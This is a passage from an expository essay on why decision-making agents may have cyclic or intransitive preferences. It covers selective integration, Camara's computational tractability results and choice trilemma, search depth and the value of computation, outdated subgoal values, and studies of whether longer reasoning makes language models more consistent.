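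In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) make the stronger claim that selective integration, a process that produces cycles, can be more accurate than exact addition. The decision maker considers one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for each option. For each attribute, the decision maker adds the higher value in full to that option's total, but adds only a fraction, 1 − *w*, of the lower value to the other's. If *w* is zero, this is ordinary addition.

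With *w* = 0.5, selective integration produces a cycle among offers D, E and F. When the program compares D with E, D keeps its full total of 5 because it loses only on price, where its value is zero. E loses on speed and reliability, so its total falls to 4.5 and D wins by 0.5. E beats F and F beats D by the same margin.

Selective integration helps because some noise enters after the decision maker has weighted the values. Suppose the better of two options has values of 6, 5 and 7, and the worse has 5, 6 and 4. Their true totals are 18 and 15, a difference of 3. With *w* = 0.5, the totals become 15.5 and 10.5, a difference of 5. If normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 is then added to the difference, the decision maker picks the better option 73% of the time with ordinary addition and 84% of the time with selective integration.

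Selective integration sometimes leads to worse choices, because it can favour a worse option that wins on more attributes. In simulations, Tsetsos and colleagues found that ordinary addition was best when there was no late noise, and that the best value of *w* rose as late noise increased. Noise in the values themselves lowered the best *w* towards zero, because winning on an attribute was then weaker evidence of which option was better.

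Four experiments tested the model on 93 people. In one, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars and chose the stream with the higher average. When the averages were equal, a little over 60% of their choices favoured the stream that won six of the nine comparisons. Slowing the presentation did not remove this bias, which suggests that haste was not the cause. People also favoured streams with more variable bars, which selective integration predicts but simple counting does not.

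Another experiment tested for cycles directly. Twenty-one people repeatedly compared the same three job candidates, whose scores on three qualities appeared as bars. Eleven significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, but only three failed the test based on the triangle inequality, which the researchers considered too conservative for their study. In all four experiments, people with more late noise, as estimated by the model, also had a higher *w*. This would be expected if people adapt to their own noise, but a correlation can't establish that they do.

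Davis-Stober and colleagues objected that the violations might be an artefact of combining different types of trial, and that the data might be explained by a model in which an option's value doesn't depend on the option it is compared with. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues called that analysis misleading and defended their original findings in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al* (2016).

Even if selective integration suits people, a designer would rarely need to build it into a machine. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying both options' values equally could work better, but they assume that the brain's limited energy rules this out. A program that adds up scores with ordinary arithmetic has almost no noise in its later stages. The argument would apply to a machine only if those stages were noisy and its designer could neither reduce the noise nor strengthen the signal.

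Biologists have found cycles in animals too. Manzini and Mariotti describe an experiment by Waite, who offered gray jays one raisin 28 cm down a tube, two raisins at 42 cm or three at 56 cm. All the birds preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but none preferred one to three. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data, four of the 12 birds significantly violated their model of changing rankings, a much higher proportion than among their own students.

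Such choices need not be mistakes. *What to make of intransitive preferences?* (Veit, 2024) discusses Houston and colleagues' mathematical model of an animal trying to survive the winter. The animal chooses between foraging options that offer equally nutritious food but differ in the risk from predators and the chance of success. When the animal is neither full nor starving, the strategy that maximises its fitness includes intransitive choices. The philosopher Samir Okasha concludes that we should judge the whole strategy rather than each choice. In this model, an option's contribution to survival must depend on what else is available, since fixed contributions could not produce a cycle. The purchasing program's cycle can't be justified this way, because offer A is worth 7 whatever the alternative.

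## What computational hardness does and does not force

The purchasing program could have avoided its cycles by adding up a few ratings. Other utility functions are much harder to maximise, and for some of them nobody knows a method that always finds the best option in a reasonable time. An agent with such a goal has to take shortcuts, but no known result about computational hardness implies that its preferences must sometimes be cyclic. Hardness forces a different trade-off, which *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) works out in detail.

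### Many linked decisions

In Camara's model, an agent makes *n* decisions, and the outcome is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, *x* = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). For an investor, xᵢ might be the income from investment *i*. Each option is a lottery, and lotteries in different decisions may depend on the same event, such as a recession. The agent must be able to choose from at least two kinds of menu. A binary menu offers up to two plans, each covering every decision. A product menu offers a few options for each decision, which the agent can combine freely.

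A product menu can have a short description but contain an enormous number of plans to search. With 100 decisions and two options for each, the description lists 200 options, but they form 2¹⁰⁰ plans (about 1.3 × 10³⁰). Each additional two-option decision doubles the number of plans.

Camara calls a choice rule rational if it always picks the plan with the highest expected utility according to some continuous utility function, which need not be the agent's real goal. A rule is tractable if a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any algorithm, can carry it out in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. If the time grows with the square of the length, for example, doubling the length quadruples the time. Checking every plan fails this test. The test is still lenient, because a program whose running time grows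 with the 100th power of the length passes it but is useless in practice.

Tractability is a property of a whole rule, not of a single choice. A program can store the best answer to every menu on a finite list and look it up when needed. The difficulty arises only when one program has to handle menus of every length. Camara's theorems therefore don't apply to a robot that never faces more than ten linked yes-or-no decisions. Such a robot could check all 1,024 plans.

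### Which utility functions are easy to maximise

Camara's first theorem concerns symmetric preferences, under which swapping the numbers between decisions makes no difference. An investor who cares only about total income has symmetric preferences. If the conjecture P ≠ NP is true, expected utility maximisation is then tractable only if the utility function is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of separate parts:

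u(*x*) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

For two investments that each pay 0 or 1, this requires u(0, 0) + u(1, 1) = u(0, 1) + u(1, 0). Total income satisfies this condition because 0 + 2 = 1 + 1, but the square root of total income does not, because 0 + 1.41 is less than 1 + 1. With the square root, a second dollar is worth less than the first, so the value of one investment depends on what the other pays. Any other curved function of total income also violates the condition. An investor who cares only about total income can therefore be a tractable expected utility maximiser only if they are risk-neutral.

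The proof shows that an agent who could quickly maximise any other symmetric utility function could also quickly solve a notoriously hard puzzle. The puzzle consists of a list of statements and a list of clauses such as "statement 1 is true or statement 2 is false". The aim is to make each statement true or false so as to satisfy as many clauses as possible. Camara turns the puzzle into a product menu in which decision *i* is whether to make statement *i* true or false. One clause is selected at random, and an option's payoff is 1 if it satisfies that clause and 0 otherwise. If the agent's utility is the largest single payoff, it is 1 when the plan satisfies the selected clause and 0 otherwise. The plan's expected utility is therefore the share of clauses it satisfies, so the best plan solves the puzzle. Other utility functions need more elaborate payoffs, but the method is the same.

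An agent with an additively separable utility function can make each decision without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. With 100 decisions and two options for each, it needs to evaluate only 200 options. But this method can do badly when the value of one payoff depends on another. In one of Camara's examples, a person is offered two pieces of fruit but can eat only one before the other spoils. For each piece, the person chooses whether to receive it if a coin lands heads or if the same coin flip lands tails. Choosing heads for one and tails for the other guarantees a piece of fruit, while choosing heads for both gives only a 50% chance of getting any. Someone who considers each piece separately will see no difference between heads and tails, because either choice gives them that piece half the time.

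Decisions can depend on each other without making the best choice hard to compute. Suppose a person chooses a city to live in and also decides whether to buy each of 99 products, such as snow boots and a swimsuit. The value of each product depends on the city but not on the other products. If there are two cities, the person can work out the best purchases for each and then pick the city with the better total. This takes 396 evaluations (2 cities × 99 products × 2 options, buying or not buying). Camara calls this kind of method dynamic choice bracketing.

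Camara uses a graph to define how many links are too many. The graph has a point for each decision, and a line joins decisions *i* and *j* unless the utility function can be written as a sum of two parts, one that ignores xᵢ and one that ignores xⱼ. The Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of points, all joined to one another, that we can produce by repeatedly deleting points or merging two joined points into one. A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *n*. In the city example, the number stays the same however many products there are. For the square root of total income, lines join every pair of decisions, so the Hadwiger number is *n*.

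If preferences need not be symmetric, expected utility maximisation is tractable only if the utility function is Hadwiger separable, assuming a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. Camara also proved a partial converse, that an agent can maximise any Hadwiger separable function in polynomial time on product menus if the function itself is quick to calculate. For symmetric preferences, lines join either every pair of decisions or none, so Hadwiger separability is the same as additive separability.

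### Three properties that an agent cannot combine

Suppose a designer wants an investment program to maximise the expected square root of total income. If P ≠ NP, no tractable program can do this on every menu. The program could instead maximise a simpler function, such as expected total income. Its choices would satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but it would be maximising the wrong function.

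Camara's proof contains a menu on which a program does very badly if it chooses for each investment separately. The menu has 100 investments, and one of 102 equally likely tickets is drawn. For each investment, the program chooses between two options. The "own" option pays 1 if the ticket with that investment's number is drawn, which has probability 1/102. The "shared" option pays 1 if ticket 101 or 102 is drawn, which has probability 2/102. A program that looks at each investment separately will always take the shared option, so all 100 investments will pay together or not at all.

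| Plan | Chance of any income | Income if the plan pays | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared option every time | 2/102 | 100 | 2/102 × 10 ≈ 0.20 |
| Own option every time | 100/102 | 1 | 100/102 × 1 ≈ 0.98 |
| Shared once, own 99 times | 101/102 | 1 | 101/102 × 1 ≈ 0.99 |

The program ignores the correlation between the investments, so it earns about a fifth of what it could have. The loss grows with the number of decisions. In a version of the menu with 10,000 investments, the program would earn about 2% of the value of taking the own option every time.

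Choosing another simple function would not solve the problem. A program that preferred an income of 0 to an income of 1 would take the own options here, but it would also turn down free money on other menus. A function that treats some investments as linked could do better on this menu. But Camara shows that any tractable expected utility maximiser must treat a large group of decisions separately, and it will choose badly on a menu built from that group.

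The general result is what Camara calls the choice trilemma. For some objectives, including the square root of total income, no choice rule has all three of these properties:

- It is tractable.
- It maximises the expected value of some continuous utility function.
- It guarantees a fixed share of the best possible payoff, however many decisions there are.

A decision rule can have any two of three properties: it is tractable, it guarantees a good payoff, and it satisfies the expected utility axioms. Maximising the true objective exactly gives up tractability, and maximising a simpler function gives up the payoff guarantee. The third option is a tractable rule that guarantees a good payoff but breaks the axioms.

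Camara's main example of such a rule is a greedy algorithm, which makes the decisions one at a time. At each step, it picks the option that gives the highest expected value of the true objective, taking its earlier choices into account and assuming that all later decisions will pay nothing. On the menu of 100 investments, it works like this:

1. For the first investment, the shared option adds 2/102 and the own option adds 1/102, so the algorithm picks the shared option.
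2. For the second, another shared option would raise the income on tickets 101 and 102 from 1 to 2. This would add only (1.41 − 1) × 2/102, or about 0.83/102. The own option adds 1/102, so the algorithm picks it.
3. The same comparison recurs for the other 98 investments, and the algorithm picks the own option each time.

The result is the plan in the last row of the table, which is the best one on this menu.

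The greedy algorithm doesn't always do so well, because it chooses each investment without considering later ones. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time. The first investment offers a choice between 1 on heads and 1 on tails, and the second offers a choice between 1 on heads and nothing. The algorithm picks heads for the first investment, because heads is more likely, and then heads for the second. The expected square root of income is 0.51 × 1.41, or about 0.72. Picking tails for the first and heads for the second would have guaranteed an income of 1, whose square root is also 1.

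Camara proves that the algorithm always achieves at least half the best possible value if the objective never falls as payoffs rise and has diminishing returns, as the square root does. To see why, suppose the algorithm finishes its greedy plan and then also receives the options in the best plan, one at a time. Each of these options was available when the algorithm made the corresponding decision, and the algorithm picked something that added at least as much. With diminishing returns, the option adds no more now than it would have added then. The extra options together therefore add no more than the greedy plan is worth, so the two plans combined are worth at most twice the greedy plan. They are also worth at least as much as the best plan alone, so the greedy plan is worth at least half as much as the best one.

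### Why the trilemma does not imply cycles

The trilemma is about the expected utility axioms as a group, and the greedy algorithm violates an axiom other than transitivity. If it settles ties by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order, all its choices from product menus follow a single ranking. This ranking orders plans by the expected value of the first investment, then by the expected value of the first two together, and so on, much as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. The ranking is complete and transitive, so it contains no cycles.

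The greedy ranking violates continuity. If A is better than B and B is better than C, this axiom requires that a gamble between A and C is worse than B when the chance of A is small enough. Let A be a plan in which only the first investment pays, B a plan in which only the other 99 pay, and C a plan in which nothing pays. The greedy ranking puts A above B and B above C, but it also puts a gamble between A and C above B, however small the chance of A. This would be a terrible way to choose between A and B, since B is worth almost ten times as much. It does less harm on a product menu, because the program never has to give up the later investments to get the first.

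Camara also describes a rule that can improve on the greedy algorithm. It runs the greedy algorithm and a tractable program that maximises some simpler utility function, calculates the true expected value of each plan, and takes the better one, so it never does worse than either. But the function it in effect maximises changes from menu to menu, so its choices can be menu-dependent. For the objective in the fruit example, where only the largest payoff counts, Camara gives a randomised algorithm that guarantees about 63% of the best value. Its choices vary even when the menu stays the same.

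Cycles would appear in pairwise choices, which are the easy part of the model. A program can calculate the expected utilities of two complete plans and pick the better one, and Camara points out that three plans are no harder. The hard part is searching an astronomical number of plans. A program could therefore use its true utility function for every pairwise choice and keep the greedy algorithm for large menus. Its pairwise preferences would be correct and transitive, so they would contain no cycle, but its choices could be inconsistent between menus of different sizes. In the coin example, it would pick heads for both investments from the full menu but would reject that plan if the only alternative was the guaranteed income of 1.

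A tractable agent can also satisfy all the axioms, including transitivity, by maximising a simpler utility function. As the investment program shows, it may then lose most of the value that its designer wanted. Transitivity does not require this loss, since the greedy ranking is also transitive and guarantees half of that value.

### The conjectures behind the theorems

Camara's hardness results depend on three conjectures about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list of three-part clauses. Each conjecture implies the one above it in this table.

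| Conjecture | What it rules out | Result that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Solving 3-SAT in polynomial time | Additive separability for symmetric preferences |
| NP ⊄ P/poly | Solving it in polynomial time, even with a short hint for each length of input | The trilemma |
| Nonuniform exponential time hypothesis | Solving it in less than exponential time, even with such a hint | Hadwiger separability |

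None of these conjectures had been proved when Camara wrote the paper in 2021. The case for P ≠ NP was that hundreds of important problems would have fast solutions if it were false, and researchers had found none after decades of trying. In a 2018 poll of theoretical computer scientists that Camara cites, 88% believed it. The other two conjectures are stronger, and Camara did not know whether the theorems need them. A proof of P ≠ NP would establish the assumption behind the first theorem but would not settle the trilemma.

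The arguments against inevitable cycles don't depend on whether the conjectures are true. In either case, the greedy algorithm is tractable and guarantees half, and a program can compare two fully described plans.

Some critics object that complexity theory concentrates on the worst case. *Tractable Choice*, Camara's 2023 summary, replies with the example of an algorithm that takes one minute on 99% of menus and a year on the rest. An agent could run it for a minute and settle for something worse if no answer had appeared. This procedure is tractable and may be sensible, but the agent is not rational as expected utility theory defines it, because the theory requires the best choice every time. On this view, anyone who dislikes worst-case analysis should relax the definition of rationality and keep the definition of tractability. For a designer, the example means that a hard utility function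 may still be easy to maximise on nearly all the menus an agent will meet.

Camara also answers the objection that people are not Turing machines. The theorems assume only that people cannot efficiently solve problems that are thought to be fundamentally hard. If someone could make the choices that are intractable under the theorems, we could use that person's choices to solve those problems, which would be an important discovery.

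### What a record of purchases can reveal

An earlier result seems to contradict Camara's. Economists usually assume that a consumer buys the affordable bundle of goods with the highest utility. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2015), in *Consumer Choice as Constrained Imitation*, note that finding this bundle is NP-hard when goods are indivisible, meaning that it is at least as hard as 3-SAT, and they doubt that people can do it optimally. We might therefore expect limited computation to have some observable effect on what people buy.

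Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) proved in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* that if a set of purchases is consistent with maximising some utility function, it is also consistent with maximising one that is easy to maximise. A shorter version, *Complexity and economics* (2011), adds that this function is easy to maximise for every possible budget. Observers who see only the purchases can therefore never conclude that the consumer must have solved an intractable problem.

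The two results are compatible because they start from different information. Echenique and his colleagues start from a finite record of purchases, which many utility functions fit, so they can pick an easy one. Camara starts from a rule that covers every menu, including every choice between two lotteries. These choices determine the utility function except for its scale and starting point, so there is no easier function to switch to. The settings also differ, since the consumer in the earlier result buys goods within a budget, while Camara's agent chooses among lotteries. Without risk, Camara's product menus would be trivial for anyone who always prefers more, because the best plan would be to take the largest amount in each decision.

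A utility function that fits a finite record may also say little about later choices. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012) explains that the functions economists construct from purchases typically take as long to describe as the record itself, so they tend to overfit it. It also reports an earlier proof, by other researchers, that no algorithm can guarantee useful predictions from any finite number of purchases without some restriction on the possible utility functions. Similarly, the success of the program that memorises the answers to a finite list of menus doesn't show that it could handle a new menu.

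The theorem of Echenique and colleagues applies only to purchases that already fit some utility function, so it does not show that consumers with limited computation will be consistent and avoid cycles. It does show that consistent purchases are no evidence of unlimited computation. The theorem also does not help a designer who has already chosen a hard objective. The investment program's purchases may perfectly fit a utility function that is easy to maximise, but the designer wanted the program to maximise the square root of total income.

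### Are the axioms themselves implausible?

*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) draws a stronger conclusion from hardness. It argues that maximising expected utility is intractable in most situations, and that Leonard Savage's axioms about preferences are therefore implausible for people and machines alike. Savage showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility, using its own probabilities. The first axiom requires complete and transitive preferences over all available acts.

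A shopper choosing from ten goods has 1,024 possible baskets to rank. The paper gives 102,247,563 as the number of comparisons this could take, but that is the number of ways to rank ten things with ties allowed. The 1,024 baskets form 523,776 pairs. Even this number is less of an obstacle than it looks, because an agent that scores each good and adds up the scores in each basket needs only ten numbers to rank all the baskets.

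Bossaerts and colleagues' argument from complexity theory is more serious. It uses the knapsack problem, in which the agent has to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Their example has ten items and a limit of 265. The best set contains three items, worth 141, 74 and 160, for a total of 375. Packing items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first, until no more fit gives only 322. The general problem is NP-hard, and they argue that many economic decisions have a similar structure.

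People perform worse on computationally harder versions of a problem. In one experiment, participants had five minutes to solve each of several knapsack problems with ten to twelve items. About 77% found the best set in the easiest problems, but only about 7% did in the hardest, even though they put more effort into harder problems. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, reviews two decades of such research and finds that complexity theory, although developed for computers, helps predict both people's performance and their effort.

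A common defence of Savage's theory is that people only act as if they maximised expected utility, without doing the calculations. Bossaerts and his colleagues reply that an agent whose choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem has solved that problem, whatever method it used. This reply works if the utility function is fixed in advance, as in the knapsack problem. But Savage's axioms require only that choices fit some utility function and some probabilities. Camara shows that certain utility functions are tractable, at least on product menus, so an agent can satisfy the expected utility axioms with limited computation. Hardness makes it implausible that the agent will both satisfy the axioms and do well at a computationally hard goal.

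The knapsack problem also gives an agent no reason to have cyclic preferences. Given two sets of items, the agent can add up their values to see which is better. Someone who fails to find the set worth 375 will still prefer it to the set worth 322 when shown both.

Comparisons become hard when a single option is hard to evaluate. Camara mostly excludes this case by assuming that menus describe each lottery plainly, but gives an example of it. A holding company offers an investor a share of its profits, which will be high if its trucks can visit a list of places by a route of a certain length. To value the offer, the investor would have to solve an instance of the travelling salesman problem, which is also thought to be fundamentally hard. An investor who guesses may choose badly. But if the investor makes one guess per company and uses it in every comparison, the preferences are transitive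 however hard the problem is, because the guesses are context-free scores.

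## Unequal prediction budgets and outdated subgoals

Many programs forecast an option's consequences again for each comparison, unlike the investor, who has one guess per company. They also look further ahead in some comparisons than in others, so they can give the same option a different value each time.

Chess programs show how limited forecasting works. A typical program examines possible sequences of moves up to a certain depth and scores the final positions with an evaluation function, a quick estimate that might count each side's remaining pieces. It then works backwards to score the moves available now, assuming that each player will choose the best continuation. Anything beyond that depth affects the score only through the estimate. In 1973 the computer scientist Hans Berliner named the resulting mistakes the horizon effect. For example, a program that looks four moves ahead will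 favour a move that wins a pawn, even if that move leads to the loss of the queen on the sixth move.

Searching every sequence further would take too long, so programs extend only some of them. Quiescence search, for instance, looks further ahead when a position is volatile, such as in the middle of an exchange of pieces. If the extra depth depends only on the position, each position still gets one score, so the extra depth doesn't make preferences intransitive. Cycles become possible when the depth used for a position depends on which other position it is compared with.

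### Two search depths

Suppose a program can evaluate three plans with a shallow search or a deep one.

| Search | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 5 | 6 | 7 | C, B, A |
| Deep | 9 | 8 | 4 | A, B, C |

Either search alone gives a consistent order. But suppose the program starts with a shallow search and runs a deep one only if the two plans' scores differ by at least 2 points. It then picks B over A (6 against 5) and C over B (7 against 6). The shallow scores of A and C differ by 2, which triggers a deep search. The program then picks A over C (9 against 4), so its preferences form a cycle. An agent that double-checks only risky actions could also end up with cyclic preferences.

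Searching to the same depth in all three comparisons would remove the cycle, but the resulting ranking could still be wrong. A program that always searched shallowly would rank C first, although the deep search ranks it last. If the program always searched deeply, it would rank A first, but the deep values are also estimates, and looking further ahead might reverse the ranking.

The cyclic program can do better than a consistent one. Suppose the deep values are correct, and each program chooses among all three plans by comparing two and then comparing the winner with the third. Like the purchasing program, the cyclic program always chooses the plan left out of the first comparison. If every starting pair is equally likely, the plan it chooses is worth 7 on average. The program that always searches shallowly always chooses C, which is worth 4.

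Unequal budgets don't cause cycles if each option has the same budget in every comparison. If the program always searched A deeply and the other two shallowly, the values of A, B and C would always be 9, 6 and 7, and the order would be A, C, B. If the budget instead depends on which pair is being compared, there are eight ways to assign shallow or deep search to the three pairs, and two of them produce cycles. One uses deep search only for A and C, and the other uses it for every pair except A and C.

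### Deciding how much to compute

A program that gave every comparison the same budget would waste time on easy choices. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, instead treated the choice of what to compute as a decision. Their approach is based on the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines as the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus a penalty for the computing. When no further computation has a positive value, the agent should stop computing and act.

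Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, applies this idea to programs that we judge only by their final choice. Such a program may have a fixed budget, pay a price for each computation, or continue until it can prove that its choice is the best. If it is allowed one more computation *c*, the expected improvement, before subtracting the cost, is

E[highest estimate after *c*] − highest estimate now.

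A computation that cannot change the choice is therefore worthless, however much it reveals.

Suppose that the program with three plans expects a deep search to shift the difference between any two plans by 4 points, with either direction equally likely. In the shallow search, B leads A by 1. Half the time, the deep search would increase that lead to 5, and the program would still pick B. The other half, it would put A ahead by 3, and the program would gain 3 points by switching. The deep search is therefore worth 1.5 points on average. It is worth the same for B and C. For A and C, the shallow gap is 2, so switching would gain only 2 points and the deep search is worth 1.

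If a deep search uses computation worth 1.2 points, the program should search deeply for the first two pairs but not the third. It will then pick A over B and B over C using the deep values, and C over A using the shallow ones, which is the original cycle in reverse. The program used its computation sensibly in each comparison, so a cycle does not show that an agent has allocated its computation badly. But the program had already calculated deep values for both A and C before the third comparison. If it had stored them, it could have avoided the cycle with almost no extra computation.

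Finding the best overall sequence of computations is usually too hard. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that Russell and Wefald considered the full problem intractable. Programs therefore often choose each computation as if they would stop after it, as in the calculation above. Russell and Wefald showed that this assumption is untenable in general, but it can work well in practice. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips moves that cannot affect the result. Both programs used the same evaluation function, and Russell and Wefald's examined significantly fewer positions. These games showed that uneven search can improve play, but they did not test whether the program's preferences were transitive.

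### Subgoals as stored values

Storing results saves computation, but stored values can go out of date. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky describes subgoals as "cached intermediate states between decisions and supergoals", meaning results the system keeps to avoid recalculating them. Even Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could not follow every position to a win or a loss, so it also had to value pieces and strategic positions, although only winning matters in chess.

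Yudkowsky gives an example of how these values depend on one another. A goal has a desirability of 14.81, and an event has an 83% chance of leading to it. The event is a subgoal, so its desirability is 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. A change elsewhere then lowers the goal's desirability to 10.06, which should lower the event's to 8.35. If the system has updated the goal but not yet the event, it will value the event (12.29) more than the goal (10.06). It would also wrongly choose the event over an alternative worth 9.

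A single outdated value cannot cause a cycle if the agent uses it in every comparison, because it is still a context-free score. A cycle can occur if some comparisons use the outdated value and others use an updated one. Suppose the delivery robot's routes A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 8. At a crossroads, the robot chooses between A and B by comparing the stored values of two subgoals, turning left towards A and turning right towards B. At the depot, it compares A with C and B with C using stored totals for whole routes. Roadworks then reduce the value of A to 7, and the robot updates A's total but not yet the value of turning left.

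| Choice | Stored values | Robot picks |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Turn left 10 (outdated), turn right 9 | A |
| B or C | Route B 9, Route C 8 | B |
| C or A | Route C 8, Route A 7 | C |

The robot would repeat these choices until it updated the value of turning left to 7, so its cycle differs from the apparent cycle in a log of preferences that changed over time. After the update, its preference order would be B, C, A. The robot's choices also depend on the order in which news spreads. If the news had reached the crossroads before the depot, the robot would have picked B over A, B over C and A over C. That ranking is transitive, but it wrongly ranks A above C.

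Programs that learn from experience can have similar delays. Suppose a robot passes five checkpoints on a route that used to deliver 10 parcels and now delivers 4. In a simple form of temporal-difference learning, a common method, the robot replaces each checkpoint's stored value with that of the next one as it passes, and replaces the last checkpoint's value with the actual result. After the first trip, only the fifth checkpoint has the new value. The fourth gets it on the second trip, and the first gets it on the fifth. Until then, the robot's valuation of the route depends on how far ahead it searches. After one trip, a robot at the first checkpoint would value the route at 10 if it used the value stored there, but at 4 if it looked four checkpoints ahead.

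Yudkowsky also uses "transitive" to describe predictions, which is different from transitive preferences. He writes that if C leads to B and B leads to A, this "usually implies that C leads to A". An exception would be a robot that usually takes the motorway when it is running late, and usually delivers early when it takes the motorway, but does not usually deliver early when it is running late.

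A preference ranks options, unlike "leads to", which connects events. If the robot wrongly combined its two predictions, it would overvalue running late, but its preferences would remain transitive if it used the same inflated value in every comparison. By contrast, the program with two search depths has cyclic preferences even if "leads to" is transitive for every event it considers.

### Does longer reasoning make language models more consistent?

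A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and the permitted length of this reasoning acts as a prediction budget. Users can often set this limit. *GIM* (2026) measured the budget's effect on tasks that combine several kinds of thinking. Raising the budget from low to high improved several models by about as much as the difference between two leading models, but a further increase added almost nothing for GPT-5.4 Pro.

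The amount of reasoning a model needs also varies between questions. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025) describes a predictor of how much reasoning a model will need, which gave higher estimates for harder mathematics and programming problems. If a model also reasons for longer about harder comparisons, it may evaluate the same option differently from one comparison to the next. There is some evidence that the length of an answer affects the preferences models express. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values models favoured in short and long answers, and found that the agreement between them depended on how many arguments the long answers contained.

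In Tuisov's theory, further computation cannot make the expected decision worse, apart from the resources it uses, because the agent can ignore the result. Language models do not always ignore results that make their answers worse. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) examined cases in which Qwen3-8B gave one answer partway through its reasoning and another at the end. When asked to choose between the two without being told which was which, the model picked the later answer more than 95% of the time, and it rarely chose the earlier one even when that was correct. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended reasoning raised overall accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it for some types of question.

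#### Studies that found more consistency

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) compared models' preferences with reasoning on and off. They built 100 "ladders", each containing seven versions of a statement, from least to most desirable. The models compared every version with the same 30 other statements, 20 times each, with each statement shown first in half the trials. A model passed for a ladder and one of the 30 statements if it chose each better version over that statement at least as often as any worse one.

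When models compared two versions from the same ladder, they preferred the better one about 97% of the time. If a model prefers version 5 to version 4 but chooses version 5 over a rival less often than it chooses version 4 over that rival, its choices violate strong stochastic transitivity. If it also chooses version 4 over the rival more than half the time, and the rival over version 5 more than half the time, its majority choices form a cycle.

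| Model | Passed, reasoning off | Passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning improved the results of five of the six models, but the gains depended on the topic. GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 56% to 90% on statements about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion.

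The pass rate may overstate the benefit of reasoning. A model that always chose the rival, however good the version, would also pass, because its rate of choosing the ladder's statements would never fall. Ajayi and colleagues also tested whether models chose better versions significantly more often. Reasoning made this trend less common in all three GPT-5.4 models, and for Nano it fell from 86.1% of cases to 76.8%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models responding less to the differences between versions.

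Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested transitivity more directly in *Sparks of Rationality* by having models compare every pair in sets of three options. One set consisted of telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth and causing a death, and staying silent and causing a death. Indifference was also an allowed answer. In this test and in tests of three other axioms of expected utility, models that reasoned before answering were consistently more rational.

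#### Studies that found less consistency

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo which of two answers followed an instruction better. In sets of three answers, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive for 4% to 8% of instructions, compared with 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive most often when the answers came from similarly capable models. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, but made its preferences non-transitive more often.

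*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the same effect on transitivity, even though reasoning made the judges more accurate. These figures average each judge's verdicts over both orders of presentation:

| Judge | Reasoning | Non-transitive triples | Agreement with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Off | 0.3% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | On | 0.7% | 87.3% |
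| Llama 3.1 8B | Off | 2.3% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | On | 4.0% | 80.0% |

Another method took only the most likely verdict in each order and ignored its strength. Non-transitivity was then much more common, at 23.4% for Llama with reasoning and 21.8% without it. Some of these cases involve ties, so they are not strict cycles. When the judges scored each answer separately, at most 0.6% of triples were non-transitive with either model. We would expect this if separate scores are close to context-free.

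Reasoning may reduce random cycles while making systematic ones more persistent. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models generally made more predictable choices when they reasoned first, but their position bias became stronger. On a scale where zero means no bias, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and changed direction for Qwen 3 8B, from 0.31 to −1.14. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that models with strong position bias are more likely to have intransitive preferences.

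More reasoning does not reliably remove other biases either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models for six cognitive biases, and none became reliably less biased as it reasoned for longer. One was anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Adding one line to the prompt to make the model repeat the number before answering reduced anchoring on every question that tested for it.

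The studies of judges used older models that gave a short explanation before their verdict, while the studies by Ajayi et al. and Tak et al. included newer models trained to reason at length. This might explain some of the disagreement, but the tasks and measures also differed. All four studies switched reasoning on or off for a whole set of comparisons, so they do not show what happens when a model reasons at length about only some of them. Researchers could test this by giving a model a large reasoning budget for one comparison in each triple and a small budget for the other two, and checking whether it produces more cycles than with equal budgets.

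## Different descriptions of the same situation

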